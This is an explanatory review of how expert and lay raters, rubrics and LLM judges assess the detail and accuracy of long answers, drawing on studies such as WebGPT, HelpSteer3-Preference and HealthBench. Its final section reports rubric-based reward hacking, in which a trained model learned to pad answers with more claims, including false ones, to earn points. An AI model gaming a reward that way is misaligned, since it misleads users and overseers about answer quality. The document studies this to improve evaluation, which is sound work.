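Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups saw different questions. The groups also saw answers from different models, so the experts may have mentioned factuality more because the answers they saw had more mistakes. The experts' justifications were also about three times as long, which left room for more reasons and could explain the whole gap between 36 and 20. Length can't explain why the crowd workers mentioned conciseness and specificity more often, since they wrote less.

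People also don't always know why they chose an answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) looked at the choices themselves, collecting 1.3 million choices between long answers, most inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. For a sample of about 5,000, the study used software to score both answers on nine properties, then fitted a formula that predicts the choice from the differences in scores. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality and specificity had weights of only 0.05 and 0.04.

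These weights don't show that people are indifferent to truth or detail. A voter who misses an error can't vote against it, and a property the software measures badly will get a low weight however much people care about it. The specificity scores came from a model built by other researchers for company earnings calls, which are very different from Reddit. The sample also mixes experts with everyone else, so it can't show how the groups differ.

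Raters can instead write down what they want before they see any answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used a nutrition or tutoring service. Each person wrote criteria for answers to three requests, then revised the criteria after reading three answers from language models. Five language models did the same task.

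For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the values for fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model's criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugars but gave no threshold. All three criteria required detail, but only the dietitian's would let a grader tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

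The lay participants also wrote no criteria about unsafe diets, while the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 before seeing the answers and 2.0 afterwards. One dietitian wrote a criterion against the paleo diet and carb cycling in response to an answer that recommended both.

The researchers conclude from these interviews that lay users care more than experts about whether an answer is easy to understand. Their counts of criteria support this for mathematics but not for nutrition. After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about understandability, while lay participants wrote 1.8. Each group had only five people, so one dietitian who wrote many criteria could account for much of the difference.

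### The errors raters notice

A rater who cares about truth can still miss a false number. Researchers can test for this by planting errors in answers and checking whether raters score those answers lower.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were about 100 or 50 words long, and some contained factual or language errors. They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees judged 200 of the same comparisons. The paper calls the master's graduates experts, but these raters weren't specialists in the questions' subjects.

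The results use Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. An answer with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Master's graduates | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
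| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score from crowd workers by 121 points, while adding major errors lowered it by only 66. Among the graduates, the shorter length lowered the score by 133 points and the major errors lowered it by 270.

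The major errors were easy to spot. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Noticing errors like these takes no medical training, so the graduates' advantage here probably came from reading more carefully. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison. The crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer, which suggests that Wu and Aji expected some of them to rush.

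A crowd worker might have noticed the coffee and still preferred the longer answer, so Wu and Aji also asked for ratings of accuracy alone. Crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors 955 and short correct answers 963. With a gap of eight points, the correct answer should win about 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A preference for longer answers can't explain this result, because both kinds of answer were short.

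The graduates did less well on small errors, which were typically invented names or wrong numbers, like the false density in ice answer C. One such error lowered a long answer's overall rating by only 25 points, but its rating for accuracy alone by 90. The graduates may have noticed some of these errors and decided that they didn't matter much. But some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, so the difference between 25 and 90 could also be chance.

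When judging helpfulness alone, the graduates rated long correct answers 229 points above short ones, while the crowd rated them 62 points above. This doesn't mean that experts are generally more susceptible to length. The crowd's ratings stayed close to 1,000 on almost everything, because careless or inconsistent choices pull all the ratings together. When choosing the better answer overall, the graduates showed the least bias towards length of any group, and GPT-4 showed the most.

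Confident wording can make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple words or complex ones. Crowd workers checked the answers for several kinds of error, and the researchers checked a subset to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers that the crowd workers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong.

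| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive ones. Complex wording didn't hide errors in this experiment, since the gap between crowd workers and researchers was about 14 points for complex answers and 20 for simple ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each type, so differences of a few points are unreliable. They also knew what they were testing for, and they accept that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

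Lack of time seems to explain the missed errors better than inattention does. When Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, crowd workers rated these lower than the alternative more than 97% of the time. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but workers probably spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, since they earned £0.60 a pair and their median pay was just over £13 an hour. In that time they had to check both answers for seven kinds of error.

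Crowd workers also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A poor general impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts. So a mark for "contains incorrect information" doesn't prove that the rater found an error.

### Irrelevant detail

Details can also be true without helping to answer the question. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that other people know what we know. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding: people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each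 explanation added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobes, a detail that contributed nothing to the argument.

Adults with no training found bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. So did students taking a neuroscience course, which suggests that a little training isn't enough to prevent this. Neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant information about the brain.

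The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so people might have been rewarding length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the two effects in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. Longer explanations got higher ratings, but mentioning the brain raised ratings independently of length. When participants had to choose between a good explanation and a bad one, they generally chose the good one unless only the bad one mentioned the brain.

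The evidence is weaker for the related claim that pictures of brains make an article more convincing than it is for the effect of text. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce the picture result in *On the (Non)persuasive Power of a Brain Image* and found little or no effect. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found the text effect in other sciences too, when an explanation included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science.

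The hydrogen bonds and lattice in ice answer B explain why ice is less dense than water. But a rater who can't tell relevant chemistry from irrelevant chemistry may give the same credit to an answer that mentions hydrogen bonds for no reason. Looking up each fact wouldn't help, because every fact could be true.

### Do experts want more detail than lay people?

One might expect lay raters to prefer coarse answers and experts to prefer precise ones. The best support comes from a study of how people name things. Most people who see a picture of a robin call it a "bird", a level between "animal" and "robin" that psychologists call the basic level. In *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991), Tanaka and Taylor tested bird experts and dog experts on both kinds of animal. In their own field, the experts often used the more specific name straight away, and they were as quick to confirm that a picture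 showed a robin as that it showed a bird. Outside their field, they named things much as other people do.

A level of detail that seems fussy to a lay rater may seem ordinary to an expert, but only on the expert's own subject. A bird expert grading an explanation of ice is a lay rater. But the experiment doesn't show which answer an expert would choose for somebody else. People who say "robin" among themselves may well say "bird" to a small child.

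Professionals who advise the public often choose the less detailed answer. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers to 25 requests in their fields. Both groups often praised answers that were short and free of jargon. One psychologist preferred a brief answer because too much information might needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another thought the person asking needed to be told to get help more than they needed a full overview of diagnosis and treatment.

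The same professionals wanted detail that a client could use. Dietitians valued exact nutrient recommendations, and one preferred an answer because it explained why each food was on the list. In the 2026 interviews, a dietitian wanted an answer to call a cereal's sugar content "high" rather than "likely high" whenever it passed 20% of the daily value. The percentage is enough to tell whether the content is high, so "likely" only makes the answer vaguer.

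Experts in the same subject can also disagree with each other. One teacher in those interviews wrote that an explanation of quadratic equations should not describe what the discriminant does (the discriminant is the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many solutions there are). Another wanted it to include what the discriminant implies. Both teachers know the mathematics, so they presumably disagree about what a student needs at that point.

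Law professors seem to prefer more detail. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 professors of contract law compare answers to questions that first-year students might ask. The professors chose the answer they would rather give to a student, without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written it. Over 2,918 comparisons, longer answers won more often and answers that scored as easier to read won less often. The study didn't deliberately vary length or readability, so these associations may reflect something else, such as better legal reasoning that took more words.

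The dietitians and the law professors were both choosing answers for people who knew less than they did, so experts who think about the reader don't always choose a simpler answer. A law student has to learn the technical language, while a patient may only need to know what to eat.

The evidence on lay raters doesn't fit the expected pattern either. WebGPT's crowd workers cited specific details as a reason for their choices more often than the experts did. In the experiment on wording, answers that crowd workers considered more complex also tended to get higher quality scores (correlation 0.53). Untrained adults also preferred explanations containing neuroscience that explained nothing.

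Lay raters often take detail as a sign of quality, while experts are better able to judge whether a particular detail is true, relevant and useful to the reader. This generalisation goes slightly beyond the evidence, since these studies measure length, complexity, specificity and jargon, which tend to occur together. A direct test would give both groups pairs of true answers that differ only in level of detail, such as "Ice is slightly less dense than water" and "Ice is 8% less dense than water". Researchers would also have to tell the raters who was asking, because otherwise experts and lay raters might imagine different readers.

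### When both groups rate the same answers

Most of these studies gave experts and lay raters different material or different tasks. MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 preference pairs, avoids this problem because two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts rated every pair on the same five-point scale (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*).

The four raters often disagreed. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for the collection, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure combines all four raters, so it doesn't show whether experts differed from crowd workers.

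The two experts disagreed on about half of the pairs, so Jha compared experts with crowd workers mainly on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie.

Ordinary disagreement between raters could produce a figure as large as the 9.2% even if expertise made no difference. If each rater independently picked the more popular answer four times out of five, then, ignoring ties, the expert pair and the crowd pair would choose opposite winners in about 11% of the cases where the raters within each pair agreed. To isolate the effect of expertise, a study would need to compare experts with crowd workers and also compare one pair of crowd workers with another. MultiPref has only two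 of each, so it can't provide the second comparison. Jha's analysis also doesn't measure level of detail, so it can't show whether the experts chose more precise answers or caught more errors.

Comparisons with LLM judges give another hint that the groups differ. Jha tested three open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. Szymanski and colleagues found a larger gap in their 2024 study, where GPT-4 was the judge:

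| Raters | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement when GPT-4 is told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Clinical psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay users, dietetics | 80% | 76% |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 76% |

The experts agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, and GPT-4 agreed with them less often than another professional would have. Telling it to act as an expert changed its agreement by four percentage points. When judging which answer was clearer, the instruction reduced its agreement with psychologists from 70% to 40%. The researchers suspect that the instruction led GPT-4 to favour technical vocabulary. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the professionals did not.

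Szymanski and colleagues suggest that LLM judges resemble lay raters because developers mostly train models on lay ratings. Jha offers a similar explanation but did not test it. Disagreement among experts might also explain the pattern. If two experts rating the same pairs disagree half the time, their labels are hard for any judge to match.

The results in law are more encouraging. Salinas and colleagues found that a 2025 model, Llama-4 Maverick, predicted the professors' majority choice about as reliably as the professor who agreed most with colleagues. But the professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, so an automated judge that always chose the model's answer would match about three-quarters of those choices without knowing any law. Agreement between an automated judge and a group of experts is more informative when reported with a baseline like this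 one.

### Which raters to use, and what they cost

The studies from 2023 and 2024 give some idea of prices.

| Raters | Task for each pair of answers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the subject (Xu and colleagues) | Choose one and write a paragraph of justification | $3.25, for 15 to 30 minutes |
| Dietitians and psychologists (Szymanski and colleagues) | Answer three questions and explain each choice | $3 ($75 for 25 pairs) |
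| Crowd workers (Hosking and colleagues) | Score both answers for overall quality | £0.30 |
| Crowd workers (Hosking and colleagues) | Check both answers for errors | £0.60 |

The expert prices are probably too low to use for budgeting. The graduates earned $3.25 for 15 to 30 minutes of work, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, while the lay users in the dietetics study earned $12 an hour. A company that needs thousands of judgments from practising dietitians or lawyers will probably have to pay them closer to their usual rates.

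Experts are worth the money when a wrong answer looks plausible to everyone else. Hiring more lay raters doesn't necessarily make up for their lack of knowledge. Suppose each lay rater has a one-in-five chance of noticing the false density in ice answer C. If five of them vote independently, the chance that a majority notices is about 6%, which is lower than the chance that a single rater does. The chance that at least one notices is about 67%. Having someone check every answer that any rater flags therefore makes more sense than taking a vote, although it also means checking false alarms.

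Lay raters can catch some errors if they have enough time. Anyone can look up the density of ice, so a lay rater with ten minutes and a reference book may do as well as a hurried chemist. Paying crowd workers for longer checks would often still cost less than hiring a specialist. But extra time won't help if the rater doesn't know which claims look suspicious, or if the answer omits a warning that the rater wouldn't think to look for.

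Lay raters are better than experts for finding out whether the intended readers understand an answer. A patient can report whether they know what "glycaemic index" means, whereas a dietitian has to guess. The raters should resemble the intended readers, so first-year law students are better judges of whether a contracts explanation written for them is clear than crowd workers or professors, who may have forgotten what confused them as students.

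Crowd workers may also be good enough for ranking a few models. In Jha's analysis, expert and crowd ratings put MultiPref's six models in the same order because many of the disagreements over individual pairs cancelled out. Jha estimates, though, that with ten models in the same range of scores, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so the disagreements may not cancel out in the same way.

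Experts can cover more requests in the same time if they write the criteria and somebody else applies them. In the 2026 interviews, an expert needed about 25 minutes per request to write criteria and revise them after seeing some answers. Szymanski and colleagues recommend bringing experts in at the beginning, before any answer can influence them, and again afterwards if the budget allows. Lay users can then add criteria about presentation, and language models can handle basic checks. Szymanski and colleagues advise against relying on models alone, because the models tended to base their criteria on what the answers already contained, including the mistakes.

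The 2024 study suggests another way to save money, with an LLM judge eliminating the weakest models and experts comparing the rest. This works if the judge's mistakes don't change which models remain. A judge that favours detail could eliminate a model for giving short, correct answers before any expert sees them.

Hiring very few experts also causes problems. Xu and colleagues had only one expert each in chemistry, law and computing, so in those fields nobody could tell a personal preference from a professional standard. If a project had hired only one of the two teachers who disagreed about explaining the discriminant, its developers might have mistaken that teacher's preference for the view of mathematics teachers in general.

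A project that can recruit both groups could give them different jobs. Experts would first check the answers for false or irrelevant details, and people like the intended readers would then choose among the answers that passed. For the ice question, a chemist would remove C, and the readers would decide between A and B. This takes two rounds of work, but it spares experts from guessing what readers want and readers from needing to know the density of ice.

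## Writing instructions and rubrics that state the level of detail

Written instructions can specify the reader and how much detail that reader needs, so that raters don't each have to imagine a reader. A rubric can assign points for that level of detail. A rubric that includes the correct figures can also help a lay rater notice a wrong one.

### The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines

*HelpSteer3-Preference* used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, so it needed instructions that all of them could apply in the same way. Each rater reads a prompt and two answers from different language models. Raters may check facts with a search engine but may not use a language model. They score each answer from 1 to 5 on five axes: helpfulness (the answer's overall quality), correctness (which includes completeness), coherence and clarity, complexity, and verbosity. The coherence and clarity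 score covers whether a reader can follow the answer and whether it contains contradictions, repetition or irrelevant material.

Raters then choose the better answer, state whether it is slightly better, better or much better, and justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. For this choice, the guidelines rank helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, verbosity, and complexity. A rating of "much better" requires a gap of at least two points in helpfulness.

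Verbosity and complexity should usually have no direct effect on the rater's choice. The rater should take marks off for complexity only when it is well above or below what the prompt leads a reader to expect, and should do so on another axis. If someone asks for a PhD-level explanation and gets one a child could follow, the answer loses marks for correctness and completeness. If an answer is too technical for an average adult and a much more accessible one was possible, it loses marks for clarity. This works well when the prompt hints at who the reader is. "Why does ice float?" gives no hint, so the rater has only the "average adult" to go by.

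Detail affects the grade in several ways, though none of the five axes is about level of detail alone. An answer can get top marks for correctness only if it leaves out no necessary details, but the guidelines don't define "necessary". For clarity, raters should generally prefer an answer that adds relevant explanation, but penalise one that is needlessly technical. Top marks for helpfulness go to answers without unnecessary information. If two answers seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one, although another passage lets them prefer an answer for being either shorter or longer.

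Three careful raters could therefore apply these rules to ice answers A and B and disagree. One thinks an answer must mention the lattice, marks A down for correctness and prefers B. Another thinks A answers the question, takes a mark off B for clarity because many adults don't know what a hydrogen bond is, and prefers A. The third considers the answers equally good and picks A because it is shorter. The guidelines specify where to record a judgment about detail, but raters have to make that judgment themselves.

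Raters' justifications suggest that detail often matters to them. In a keyword search, about 31.2% of the justifications contained a word associated with verbosity and 9.2% a word associated with complexity, compared with 49.4% for correctness and 49.5% for coherence. The verbosity words include "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough" as well as "long" and "concise", so the 31.2% combines raters who wanted more detail with raters who wanted less. "Depth" counts as complexity, and "informative" and "missing" count as correctness.

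A rater who mentioned length didn't necessarily break the rules, since length may have settled a tie or made an answer unclear. Still, 31.2% is high for an axis that should usually have no direct effect. The true share could be higher, because the search misses other wordings and the published set leaves out pairs on which raters disagreed widely.

NVIDIA also trained language models to grade the same pairs. Their instructions do include level of detail as a criterion, worded as "enough detail without being too verbose", but a grader still has to guess how much detail is enough.

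### One question under three rubrics

The *grain* of a rubric is how finely its criteria divide a good answer, from one holistic score to a list of a dozen facts. It can determine whether a coarse or a precise answer scores higher.

Suppose a grader scores ice answers A, B and C under three rubrics. The first is holistic and uses the five-point correctness scale from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The second is a fact list with one point for each of these:

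- Ice is less dense than liquid water.
- Hydrogen bonds hold its molecules together.
- The molecules form an open hexagonal lattice.
- The density of ice is about 917 kg per cubic metre.
- The density of water is about 1,000.

The third rubric specifies the reader and deducts points. It has one version for a twelve-year-old who has learned about density but not chemical bonds, and another for a first-year chemistry student.

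| Criterion | Twelve-year-old | Chemistry student |
|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than water | +5 | +5 |
| Mentions hydrogen bonds | 0 | +2 |
| Describes the open lattice | 0 | +2 |
| Gives the density of ice as about 917 | +1 | +1 |
| Gives the density of water as about 1,000 | +1 | +1 |
| Uses terms this reader won't know without explaining them | −3 | −3 |
| States anything false | −6 | −6 |

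The totals are as follows.

| Rubric | A | B | C, if the grader spots the error | C, if the grader misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic (out of 5) | 4 or 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Fact list (out of 5) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| For a twelve-year-old (out of 7) | 5 | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| For a chemistry student (out of 11) | 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

Under the fact list, B scores five times as many points as A, whoever is asking. C also scores well above A, even when the grader spots the error, because an answer with a false density loses only the point that a correct one would have earned. When the reader is named, A ranks first for the twelve-year-old and B ranks first for the student. C ranks last for both if the grader spots the error.

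To achieve this, the penalty has to outweigh all of C's true details. For the student, a penalty of four would leave C ahead of A, and an answer with more true details would need a larger penalty.

Capping the points for detail is less effective. If the fact list allowed at most two points beyond the first, A would get 1 and B would get 3. C would also get 3, because it still has three true details and needs only two to reach the cap. A grader who noticed the false density could not mark C below B.

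The number of items on the list also affects how much each topic counts, even if the author doesn't intend it. If the author splits "open hexagonal lattice" into "open" and "hexagonal", B and C each gain a point and A gains nothing. GRANOLA's informativeness score has a similar problem when someone adds a level to the answer key. Rubric authors can avoid this by deciding how much a topic is worth before dividing it into items.

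The wording of a rubric item also affects the score. C would earn a point for "Gives the density of ice", since it does give a density, but not for "Gives the density of ice as about 917", which also shows a lay rater what to look for. Specific wording helps only with facts that the rubric's author thought to list. If an answer had the right densities but called the lattice cubic, a lay rater might well miss the error.

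### Grading sentences or whole answers

Graders can also change the level of detail at which they judge an answer by reading it one sentence at a time. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), first released as *LongQAEval*, tested this on medical questions, which raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to skip. Its 300 question-answer pairs came from 100 real patients' questions, each with one answer from physicians and two from language models.

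Six physicians graded the answers, with three assigned to each pair. Each physician graded half their pairs as whole answers and half by sentence, with up to six sentences sampled from each answer. They judged whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it communicated risks. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, which treats every grade as equally likely by chance. The two figures for sentences reflect two ways of scoring them.

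| Judgment | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can often check a factual sentence by itself, but its relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Whether an answer communicates risks depends partly on what it omits, which a physician can't see by reading one sentence. Agreement on correctness was also high because almost every sentence was correct, so the physicians had few errors to disagree about, and this kind of kappa doesn't adjust for that.

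Grading by sentence greatly raised the correctness scores of short answers. The physicians' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 out of 1 when graded whole and 0.99 when graded by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and the score for the longest answers, from a Llama model, stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers confused length with information. The graders may also have marked short answers down for omissions, which can't be found by grading single sentences. Either way, they seem to have counted detail as part of correctness when they graded whole answers.

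Grading each sentence took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading the whole answer. Grading only three sentences cut the time by about half, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from grading six. This is good enough for comparing models across many answers, but risky for judging a single answer. If an eight-sentence answer contains one false sentence, a random sample of three will miss it five times in eight.

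### Rubrics for patients and clinicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for every conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that the conversations include both lay people and healthcare providers. Two of HealthBench's seven themes concern detail directly. One tests whether a model adapts its language to a clinician or a lay person, and the other tests whether an answer has the right depth.

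HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with a similar design. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Each rubric is written for one conversation, so its author can decide what that asker needs, as in the third ice rubric. The grader then only has to check whether the answer meets each criterion, without guessing who the asker is.

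Physicians still disagree about whether answers meet the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found disagreement in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of them graded by two physicians. Physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" that often but at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so the observed rate is only about a third lower than chance. The original HealthBench study found that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the category, and agreed with GPT-4.1 at rates in the same range. GPT-4.1's macro F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.709.

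These figures cover 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, so they don't show how well physicians agree on criteria written for one question. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers other professions, two experts applied detailed, task-specific rubrics to answers for 101 tasks and reached a kappa of 0.589, so specific criteria don't remove disagreement either.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. This suggests that stating who is asking and why could help physicians agree. However, the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the study didn't test adding the missing context.

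Later benchmarks separate the two audiences more clearly. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as having 525 cases, all of them conversations with clinicians. *ClinConsensus* labels 1,496 of its cases as professional and 1,004 as lay. It has exactly 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. A fixed number makes scores easier to compare, but it may be a poor fit for patients' simpler questions, because a two-sentence answer could be all the patient needs and still score zero.

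### Penalties for length

Rubrics like these tend to reward longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 800 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length, even though only the requested amount of detail had changed.

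Length itself may not raise an answer's score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six of its LLM judges, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models averaged about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, and their mean scores were 0.875 and 0.868 respectively. Longer answers to a question did better because they met more criteria. A rubric can therefore reward detail even when the judge has no preference for long answers.

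HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, deducts 7.8 points for the same length on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original benchmark. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and scored 25.3 after the deduction, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged 1,700 and scored 41.2. KMed-31B lost about 19 more points for length than GPT-5.6-sol did, so it would have been about three points ahead without the deduction.

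A length penalty applies to true and false details alike. Ice answers B and C are the same length, so the penalty can't separate them. The penalty can also discourage necessary detail. *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on HealthBench Professional, found that answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest mean rubric score, 0.47, because they left out required items. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. Instructing the system to cut introductions and filler but keep drug doses, time limits and warning signs reduced the average length from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. This instruction is more useful than "be brief" because it specifies which details matter.

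### Coarse and fine rubrics for LLM judges

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compares four levels of rubric detail on HealthBench questions. LLM judges from the Qwen family used no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared between questions, or criteria that physicians wrote for each question. The judges were best at picking the good answer over the bad one when they used the physicians' criteria. With coarser rubrics, they often decided that both answers met the criteria, which produced ties.

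The bad answers in this test were unusually easy to reject. A model wrote them to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions, so they would often have failed to address the question asked. Question-specific criteria are well suited to catching this failure, but the test doesn't show whether they would help a judge separate B from C, which address the same question.

*RubricsTree* (2026) replaced general principles for judging health assistants with small yes/no criteria. Agreement with a panel of six experts on individual criteria rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. For AI research assistants, *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges detected more errors when they examined an answer in pieces than as a whole. Adding a rubric raised the accuracy of one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 33.7 points when it graded pieces of the final answer, but rubrics were less reliable for grading the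 steps leading up to that answer.

Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't always help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested two 2024 models on student essays and on answers to written instructions. Human experts had given each answer to the instructions an overall score and had also answered a list of yes/no questions about it. The two methods ranked the answers quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order. The same experts did both, so much of the difference probably came from the change of rubric.

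GPT-4o's overall scores correlated with the experts' at 0.54. Its answers to the yes/no questions correlated with the experts' at 0.46 when it answered them one at a time, but at 0.17 when it answered them all at once, because it then said "yes" to nearly everything. The researchers note that scoring by the share of "yes" answers weights every criterion equally, as the ice fact list does. On the essays, GPT-4o agreed more with human graders when it had examples and extra context and scored each criterion separately.

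Partial credit is another difficulty, because coarse answers often meet only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires an explanation of why ice is less dense, "its molecules are further apart" might deserve half a point. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between LLM judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher when they chose between "met" and "not met" than when they also had a middle option. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a third option gives graders more ways to disagree. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three LLM judges were stricter than human experts, probably because the experts gave more credit for partial answers.

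Authors can avoid the middle option by writing a criterion for each level of detail they want to reward. "States that the molecules are further apart in ice" could earn one point, and "describes the open lattice" could earn another. A coarse answer then gets partial credit without the judge having to decide what counts as half.

Clearer wording may not be enough to make grades match human judgment, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote unclear rubrics without using human ratings. LLM judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. If a rewritten criterion specifies the wrong level of detail, every judge can follow it and make the same mistake.

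### Training a model on a list of facts

A rubric's weights matter more when developers use it to train a model, because the model learns to produce whatever earns points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One LLM judge supplied the reward during training. Three stronger judges then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, first with the rubrics and then without them.

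In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed when the judges had no rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
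| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. In effect, training had moved the model from answers like A towards answers like C. The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a set of HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries, and about 30% of the criteria in that set described content to avoid.

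Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than foreseeing every false or useless detail a model might add. A general deduction for any false statement, like the one in the third ice rubric, covers unforeseen errors, but the judge then has to check every claim instead of looking for a few listed facts.

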